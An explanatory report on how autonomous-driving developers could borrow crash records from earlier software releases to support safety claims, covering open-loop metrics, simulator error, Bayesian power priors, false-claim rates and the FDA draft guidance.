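Several recent studies have tested whether software that does well on fixed recordings (open-loop tests) also drives well when its decisions affect what happens next (closed-loop tests). *DriveHierarchy* (September 2026) ranked vision-language models, which process both images and text, on three levels of open-loop test and compared each ranking with their closed-loop results. Models that did better in open-loop tests usually drove better, but the relationship was weakest for the most complex skill. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relationship, was 0.664 for recognising what is in a scene, 0.596 for combining that information, and 0.418 for higher-level reasoning.

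*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planning software on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second planned path while other traffic follows its recorded course. In Bench2Drive, the software drives 220 simulated routes with traffic that reacts. The paper also examines an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took.

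| Open-loop measure | Methods compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying within the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

The first result matters most for a simple disagreement rate, which also measures how far two drivers' choices differ but not whether the difference is dangerous. A smaller distance should mean better driving, so −0.36 is in the expected direction, but with only seven methods it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

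The 0.90 correlation is encouraging for richer measures, but less so for a claim about crashes. The closed-loop score penalises slow driving as well as collisions, which helps explain why progress predicted it so well. A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision-avoidance score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. The collision measure had the lowest correlation of the NAVSIM measures, but all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which left little variation. With only eight methods, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

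Fixed traffic also makes some unsafe manoeuvres look safe. In NAVSIM, a car that cuts in closely may appear safe because the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve.

These correlations come from comparing software from different developers, which may differ far more than two releases from the same developer. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a Waymo study that found a regular mathematical relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold between families. Comparisons between releases might therefore work better than the table suggests, at least until the developer changes the model's architecture. But the Waymo models were trained with different amounts of data and computing power, and the result doesn't show that a small change in open-loop behaviour would predict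 a small change in serious crashes.

### Errors in the simulator

A closed-loop simulator can continue the scene after a disagreement, but it makes errors too. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, where the software passes in the simulator but would fail on the road, from false alarms, where the reverse happens. False confidence is the greater danger for a safety claim. If the simulator missed half of the crashes that would occur on the road, the developer would need 75,000 clean disagreements instead of 37,500. False alarms mainly take up engineers' time. If one resolved disagreement in 1,000 produced a false crash, engineers would have to investigate about 38 false crashes in 37,500 disagreements, and would be under some pressure to explain them all away.

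The larger calculation works only if the simulator misses crashes at random. If it never simulates a cyclist reacting badly to a sudden stop, it will miss every crash of that kind, and adding disagreements will not help. A second simulator might help. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a test in which a car strayed from its lane in one simulator but not in the others. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't imply that they match real driving, partly because they may share modelling errors.

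Simulators are improving. Waymo said in 2020 that it used simulated road users who respond when new software puts the car in a different position from the recorded one. In February, Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, which generates camera and lidar data. It said that methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually if the new route differs too much from the original, whereas the World Model can generate what the car would have seen. This addresses the right problem, because disagreements take the simulated car off the recorded path. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that a learned simulator's success in matching recordings does not establish that it is accurate after the car leaves that path.

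The review found that research still falls some way short of the evidence a discount needs. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one of four types of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and using several doesn't by itself show that an error in one causes an error in another. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly say that no rigorous method yet translates a simulator's accuracy into a measurable risk.

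Luo and colleagues offer a partial solution. They run some tests both in simulation and on the road, use these pairs to learn how the two are related, and then add many tests from simulation alone. With n paired tests and k simulated ones, the variance of the estimated average is

(1/n) · [1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)] · Var(F)

where F is the real-world measurement and ρ its correlation with the simulated one. Even with unlimited simulated tests, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance by about four fifths, and a correlation of 0.45 by only a fifth. The method also works with logs from an earlier version of the software in place of a simulator, which makes it another way to borrow from old releases. It corrects the simulator's average error instead of assuming there is none. But Luo and colleagues estimate average performance and leave rare failures aside, and a developer would need real crashes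 on the new release to learn how simulated crashes relate to them.

### Medical discounts based on similarity

Medical statisticians have methods for setting a discount before seeing the new outcomes. One is the propensity-score-integrated power prior, which *From priors to performance* reviews. A propensity score is the probability that a patient with given characteristics, such as age and disease severity, belongs to the new study rather than the old one. The analyst groups patients with similar scores and gives each group its own fixed a0, based on how much the old and new patients' scores overlap. The scores use only characteristics recorded at the start, so the new results cannot influence the discount.

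The driving equivalent would compare the roads, weather and hours in which the two releases drove. This would correct for a fleet that had moved from city streets to freeways, but two releases could drive in identical conditions and still behave very differently. *PPD-CPP* similarly criticises the medical version for balancing only recorded characteristics. A discount based on measured differences in behaviour is meant to account for what these comparisons miss.

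Elastic and calibrated power priors provide a formula for turning a measured difference into a discount. *PPD-CPP* gives it as

a0 = 1/(1 + exp(a + b·log S))

where S measures how far apart the old and new data are, and a and b determine how quickly the discount takes effect. Analysts usually fix a and b from two thresholds: the largest difference they would still call compatible, and the smallest they would call incompatible. In medicine S normally compares outcomes, so with a few crashes it would have the same weakness as the normalized power prior. A developer could instead let S be the proportional rise in the crash rate that the resolved disagreements have not excluded.

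Suppose a safety team wants a discount of 0.9 for a rise of 5%, and 0.1 for a rise of 50%. This gives b ≈ 1.9 and exp(a) ≈ 34, so a rise of 10% gets a discount of 0.71, the same as before. The results match because the team's thresholds happened to give values close to 2 and 40. With b = 2 and exp(a) equal to the number of old crashes, the elastic formula becomes 1/(1 + y0·S²), the conversion used for the commensurate prior. A team that fixed a and b permanently would lose a useful feature of the commensurate version, which gives each old mile less weight as the old record grows.

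In 2017, Haddad and colleagues proposed a related discount function for medical device trials, to control how much weight simulated patients receive alongside real ones. It is a useful precedent for driving because it discounts simulated evidence in its own right.

*PPD-CPP* can also give each old observation its own discount. A fleet could do the same by keeping the old miles on which the two releases agree and dropping those around each disagreement. This could be badly misleading, because crashes tend to happen in difficult situations, where releases are also more likely to disagree. If 10 of the 40 old crashes fell within the dropped miles, the old rate would fall from 0.8 to about 0.6 with hardly any loss of distance. With the remaining miles fully weighted, the new release's upper bound would drop from 1.02 to about 0.81, although nobody had shown that the new software would have avoided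 those ten crashes.

### Combining behaviour with age

A discount based on behaviour reflects what an update changed, but checking it requires the software, the logs and the simulator, whereas anyone with a list of releases can check an age-based discount. A developer could also influence the result by choosing the threshold or the logs, so an independent reviewer would have to approve both in advance.

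Age still matters because some changes don't appear when two releases process the same recordings. Traffic and roads change, sensors wear out, and the company may alter how its staff assist the cars remotely. New sensors are a particular problem, since old recordings can't show exactly what they would have detected. A combined rule can include both sources of doubt:

s² = k·w² + (c·B)²

Here k is the number of releases elapsed, and w is the typical change per release that the comparison cannot detect. B is the proportional rise in crashes that the comparison has not ruled out, and c allows for errors in the simulator. With c = 1, the analyst accepts the simulator's results without adjustment. The discount is then 1/(1 + y0·s²), as before.

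The table uses a single old record of 40 crashes, with w = 0.05 and c = 1. This w is half the value used for drift by age alone, because B now accounts for part of the change. The last column assumes the new release has four crashes in 5 million miles.

| Releases elapsed | Rise not excluded (B) | s | Discount | Safer than 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 | 0.67 | Claim |
| 5 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.53 | Claim |
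| 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 | No claim |
| 5 | 30% | 0.32 | 0.20 | No claim |

Age noticeably affects the discount when the comparison excludes all but a small rise, but hardly matters when a large rise remains possible. That pattern seems right, though the numbers depend on w and c, which are guesses.

To replace the guesses with evidence, a developer would need many past pairs of releases with known crash rates. It would calculate B for each pair by replay, then check whether pairs with a larger B had a larger difference in crash rates. The developer can calculate B even for old releases if it has kept the software, but crash rates are harder to measure precisely. If each release has about eight crashes, chance alone gives the difference in log rates a variance of about 0.25, while a typical real gap of 10% adds only 0.01. Detecting that addition at two standard errors above zero would take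 about 5,400 independent pairs, or more than two centuries at one release every 16 days. Detecting a typical gap of 30% would take about 115 pairs, or five years.

Comparing every release with every other would not solve this, because twenty releases form 190 pairs but still have only 20 crash counts. Larger fleets would help more. With 80 crashes per release, about 100 pairs would be enough to detect the 10% gap. Minor contacts could provide counts of that size much sooner, but the developer would then be calibrating the rule for minor contacts.

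Even a large collection of past pairs would lack releases that performed badly in replay. A responsible developer does not deploy them, so nobody learns what their crash rates would have been. The available pairs would mostly have small values of B, and the rule would be least reliable for the updates that most need a heavy discount. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help, in which a developer makes controlled changes to the software, compares a limited retest with a full one, and counts the important failures that the limited retest misses. This could be done on a test track, where a bad release can fail without endangering the public.

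Until someone has done this work, a developer could calculate one discount factor from age and another from behaviour, and use the lower one. Dangerous disagreements in a replay would then reduce borrowing immediately, but their absence could not raise the factor above the value calculated from age.

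## How often would a discounted analysis call an unsafe release safe?

A developer can calculate in advance how often any discounting rule would pass an unsafe release. For a given old record and discount, the invented fleet's test (a 95% upper bound below 1.2 crashes per million miles) is equivalent to a maximum number of crashes for the new release.

### Counting the crashes that still permit a claim

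A release with a true rate of exactly 1.2 is no safer than the benchmark, so claiming otherwise would be a false safety claim. It would average six crashes in 5 million miles. With no borrowing, it passes if it has two or fewer, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of that:

e^(−6) · (1 + 6 + 6²/2) = 25 · e^(−6) ≈ 6.2%

The figure isn't exactly 5% because crash counts are whole numbers. A discount of 0.2 raises the limit to three crashes, which adds the probability of exactly three, 36 · e^(−6), and brings the total to 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other discounts and true rates.

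| a0 | Most crashes allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.8 | True rate 1.2 | True rate 1.6 | True rate 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 24% | 6% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 43% | 15% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 89% | 61% | 31% | 5% |
| 1 | 12 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 94% | 58% |

Raising the discount from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the chance of a correct claim for a release at 0.8, but quadruples the chance of a false claim for a release at the benchmark. Under full pooling, even a release with twice the benchmark rate would pass more than half the time. Worse releases are less likely to pass, so the false-claim rate for each discount is highest in the column for 1.2.

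### Why strict error control removes the gain

The old record is fixed before the new release is on the road, so every method of borrowing amounts to a rule about the new crash count. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, used this fact to prove that borrowing can't make correct claims more likely without also making false ones more likely. Their proof applies wherever one test is the most powerful available at a given error rate. For a one-sided test of a Poisson rate, that test calls the release safe if the new count is below a set limit. A borrowing method with the same error rate can at best match that test's power.

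Their example is the trial in 40 children described earlier, in which the drug must achieve a response rate above 20%. Without borrowing, the trial needs 13 responders and has a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Adding the adult data at half weight lowers the requirement to 12 responders and raises the false-positive rate to 8.8%. The analysts could restore the 4.3% rate by requiring a posterior probability of 97% instead of 95%, but the trial would need 13 responders again.

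The same thing happens in the invented fleet. To bring the false-claim rate at a0 = 0.5 back to 6%, the developer would have to raise the required confidence from 95% to about 99.2%. The release would then again pass only with two crashes or fewer. Full pooling would require about 99.9% confidence.

Dynamic borrowing doesn't avoid the problem. With the settings used earlier, a new release can have up to four crashes and still pass under the normalized power prior, the spike-and-slab prior, the MAP prior or a fixed discount of 0.3. The four methods therefore approve the same releases, although their probabilities differ. Each has a 29% chance of passing a release whose true crash rate is at the benchmark and a 63% chance of passing one at 0.8.

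In *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023) suggest that a fair way to judge a borrowing method is to compare it with a test that ignores the old data but has the same raised error rate. For a0 = 0.5, that test allows six crashes in 5 million miles and is identical to the borrowing analysis. A developer who borrows at half weight is therefore in effect asking for a more lenient limit and using the old record to justify it.

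The proof has exceptions. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is most powerful when a trial studies one drug in several diseases, so sharing information between the groups can help. A developer judging one release in several cities might benefit similarly, but by borrowing between cities rather than from earlier releases.

### Error rates in clinical trials

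Even a small amount of favourable prior information can noticeably raise the false-positive rate. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) gives the example of a medical device whose rate of adverse events must be below 12%. In a trial of 100 patients with a nearly uninformative prior, a device exactly at the limit passes 1.5% of the time and a device with a 5% rate passes 62% of the time. An optimistic prior, equivalent to 0.8 events among about 17 earlier patients, raises these figures to 7.6% and 88%. With 200 patients the prior matters less, but it still raises the false-positive rate from 1.6% to 4.7%.

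Lee's prior carries about a sixth as much information as the new trial. In the invented fleet, half-weight borrowing adds five times as many miles as the new release has driven, so a much larger effect on the error rate is unsurprising.

Lee also describes a check that regulators recommend for informative priors, which is to calculate the probability of success before the new trial begins and make sure it isn't too high. For the invented fleet, the predicted chance that the new release will pass, based on the discounted old record, is 43% at a0 = 0.2, 86% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 1. At half weight, the upper bound from the old record alone is 1.14, which is low enough for the developer to make the claim before the release has driven at all. The developer would lose the claim only if the new release then crashed too often.

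*Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (Viele, Berry and colleagues, 2014) compares several methods of borrowing historical data in a hypothetical trial with 200 patients on a new treatment and 200 controls. In an earlier study, 65 of 100 control patients had responded. Without borrowing, the false-positive rate stayed below 2.5%, and the trial had about a 70% chance of detecting a 12-point improvement when the true control rate was 65%.

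Pooling the earlier controls improved both error rates when the true control rate was between about 61% and 67%, which Viele and colleagues call the "sweet spot". If the true rate was 80%, pooling pushed the false-positive rate towards 20%. A power prior with a weight of 0.4 raised the false-positive rate much less, but it kept rising as the true control rate moved further from the rate in the earlier controls. With dynamic methods, the false-positive rate peaked and then fell.

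The invented fleet has no sweet spot. Its old crash rate is below the benchmark, so borrowing makes the new release more likely to pass whatever its true rate. But the false-claim rate can't keep growing as the new release gets worse, because the release has to beat a fixed benchmark, whereas a treatment in the clinical trial can be useless at any control rate.

The fixed human benchmark is itself an estimate, which adds another source of error. Viele and colleagues warn that comparing patients with a fixed historical rate, instead of a control group, ignores the uncertainty in that rate. In their example, such a trial had a false-positive rate above 20% when the true control rate was 70% instead of the assumed 65%. If human drivers really had 1.0 crashes per million miles, a release no better than them would pass 12% of the time without borrowing and 76% of the time at half weight.

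At least one trial has accepted a higher error rate. The planners of Tigris, a sepsis trial, used the earlier EUPHRATES trial to build a prior that favoured the treatment. They acknowledge in *Bayesian methods: a potential path forward for sepsis trials* that a treatment with no effect would have more than a 5% chance of being declared successful. They rejected a stricter threshold because it would cancel the gain from borrowing.

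### The case for averaging over plausible releases

Viele and colleagues argue that the likelihood of extra false positives matters more than the mere possibility of them. Suppose researchers knew that the old and new control groups had the same true response rate. Pooling the data would be correct, but a rule against any increase in the error rate would forbid it, because the old data might by chance have been misleading.

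*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the permitted error rate depends on how much the old and new data conflict. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, object that the underlying calculation fixes both the true control rate and the old data, although under the model, that rate produced the data. If analysts doubt that the old and new groups are alike, Friede and Röver would have them include a possible difference in the model, as a commensurate prior does, instead of adjusting the threshold for success.

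The invented fleet illustrates their objection. Before either record is seen, if the old and new software both have a true rate of 1.2, full pooling has only about a 4% chance of leading to a false claim. The 99% in the first table applies once the old record is known to contain 40 crashes. Software with a rate of 1.2 would have 40 or fewer crashes only 0.4% of the time, so a new release at the benchmark would almost certainly be worse than the old software. How much the 99% matters therefore depends on how often updates make driving that much worse.

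On this view, the developer should ask what share of the releases that pass are unsafe. A Bayesian analysis keeps that share below 5% on average if its prior describes the real variation between releases. The next table checks this for two possibilities. The calculations assume that new releases vary around the old rate by a typical amount s on the log scale, as in the commensurate prior, and allow for uncertainty in the old rate.

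| a0 | Unsafe share of passing releases, s = 0.2 | Unsafe share of passing releases, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 20% |
| Share of all releases, before testing | 5.6% | 22% |

If updates usually change the crash rate by about 20%, half-weight borrowing looks acceptable, despite its 61% false-claim rate at the benchmark. If s is 0.5, almost a tenth of the releases that pass are unsafe. The last two rows are nearly the same, so full pooling's apparently low error rate comes almost entirely from the assumption that most releases are safe rather than from testing them.

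Averages can also hide how often unsafe releases are approved. If a release came out every 16 days and each drove 5 million miles, half-weight borrowing with s = 0.2 would lead to about two unsafe releases being approved every three years, compared with about one every 19 years without borrowing.

Another approach is to average the false-claim rate over unsafe releases only. *Alternative prior specifications and extension to hybrid-controlled trials in Bayesian designs* (2026) notes that this reduces to the strict standard if the analyst considers only one borderline value. In the invented fleet, averaging over all releases worse than the benchmark lowers the false-claim rate at half weight from 61% to 50% with s = 0.2, and to 34% with s = 0.5. Both rates are still high, so the case for borrowing depends on unsafe releases being rare.

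### What would make the prior defensible

The Bayesian argument is sound if the developer can show, with evidence other than the new release's few crashes, that large deteriorations are rare. Based on simulations, *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* similarly recommends dynamic borrowing only when analysts can rule out large differences beforehand or when the method performs well across a wide range of differences.

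For driving software, that evidence would include how much each previous update changed the crash rate. The record would have to include updates that the company later recalled or withdrew, since a history of only successful releases would make s look too small. The new release would also have to drive on similar roads, and a comparison on the same inputs would have to rule out a large rise in crashes. The published version of Lee's tutorial, *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, warns that results for medical devices can change substantially from one generation to the next and calls similarity between studies the key difficulty.

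Fleets have an advantage over drug trials because a company that issues more than 20 releases a year could record a predicted range for each release's crash rate and later check how often the actual rate fell within it. This would take years, and no company appears to have published such a check for driving software. Until one does, the false-claim rate at the benchmark seems a better guide than an average over an untested prior.

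The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting an effective drug can leave patients without a treatment, but rejecting a driving release with a crash rate of 0.8 may do little harm if the fleet can keep using old software with the same crash rate. This favours a strict test for ordinary updates. The case for a strict test is weaker when an update repairs a dangerous fault, because delay leaves vehicles driving with that fault.

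### What the FDA draft asks for

The FDA draft largely accepts the Bayesian position. It suggests matching a conventional false-positive rate when the prior is uninformative, or when a trial uses Bayesian methods mainly to manage a complex adaptive design. For priors that borrow outside data, it allows companies to interpret the posterior probability directly, or to weigh the losses from approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. It also advises against using the increase in false positives to measure how much an analysis borrows, partly because that increase is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior assumes there is one. *Beyond the classical type I error* (Best, Ajimi and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that designs with informative priors can't strictly control the classical error rate and that other measures may suit them better.

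In return, companies have to justify the prior in detail. They should explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible, and why the old data are relevant given their age and any important changes since the data were collected. They should review all relevant evidence, including evidence against the treatment, and describe how they avoided selecting favourable studies. They also need to give a reason for each setting that affects the discount.

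The draft asks companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the new data, including the case where the treatment has no effect. It also asks them to use some pessimistic assumptions, compare the design with simpler ones, and report the final results with different degrees of borrowing. A developer following this advice would have to include the 61% in its safety case, even if it argued that the average in the second table was more relevant.

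The guidance does not appear to be final. FDA's page for it carried the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation" in February 2026, and Friede and Röver still called it a draft in October. The boundary between the two standards is also unsettled. According to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*, the biotechnology trade group BIO asked the agency to clarify when it expects companies to match traditional error rates.

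### Safeguards for driving releases

Fixing the discount before the new release's crashes come in would stop the developer from choosing one to fit the result. A developer free to choose afterwards could always pick full pooling, with its 99% false-claim rate. The FDA draft suggests that companies may benefit from choosing the borrowing method before they see even the old results. That is no longer possible for an existing crash record, but a developer could adopt one rule now for all its future releases. A fixed discount is inflexible, though, and engineers may learn after deployment that an update changed more than they expected. When the old record favours the release, letting them reduce the weight on that record but never increase it would solve most of this problem.

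Publishing the tipping point, the smallest weight on old miles that supports the claim, would prevent a developer from hiding how much its conclusion depends on those miles. A reader who thought an old mile was worth a tenth of a new one could see that the invented fleet's claim fails. The calculation is easy, but readers can check it only if the developer also publishes miles and crashes for each release. Publishing the tipping point doesn't by itself prevent a false claim.

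A minimum number of new miles would prevent a release from being called safe on its predecessors' record alone. In the invented fleet, raising the minimum from 5 million to 10 million miles would lower the false-claim rate at half weight from 61% to 46%, and the chance of a correct claim would still be 89%. A fleet of Waymo's size would need about 18 days to drive 10 million miles, which is longer than the average gap between Tesla's recent versions. The minimum would also expose the public to some risk, because an unsafe release would have to drive those miles too. Over 10 million miles, a release at the benchmark would average four more serious crashes than one at 0.8.

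Capping the effective miles would stop a long record from outweighing the new one. Suppose the old software had 400 crashes in 500 million miles, ten times the current record. With a fixed discount of 0.2, a new release could then pass with as many as 27 crashes in 5 million miles, 4.5 times the benchmark rate. With a cap of 15 million effective miles, it could pass with at most four crashes, however long the old record became. However, more good releases would fail. A release with a true rate of 0.8 crashes per million miles would have a 63% chance of passing, compared with 89% under half-weight borrowing from the current record. A cap of 5 million effective miles would be too low to help, because the limit would stay at two crashes.

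The remaining safeguard is to have someone other than the developer set the discount, the cap and the definition of a release. This would prevent a company from building its commercial interests into settings that outsiders find hard to judge. Outside review would take time and require access to confidential engineering information, and a reviewer who loses nothing from delay might be too cautious. Reviewing every update separately could be impractical, so the reviewer could set rules for broad classes of update and check how the developer classifies them. The reviewer could also choose an acceptable error rate and derive the discount from it. For the invented fleet, tolerating about a 15% chance of passing a release at the benchmark would mean a limit of three crashes and a discount below 0.275.
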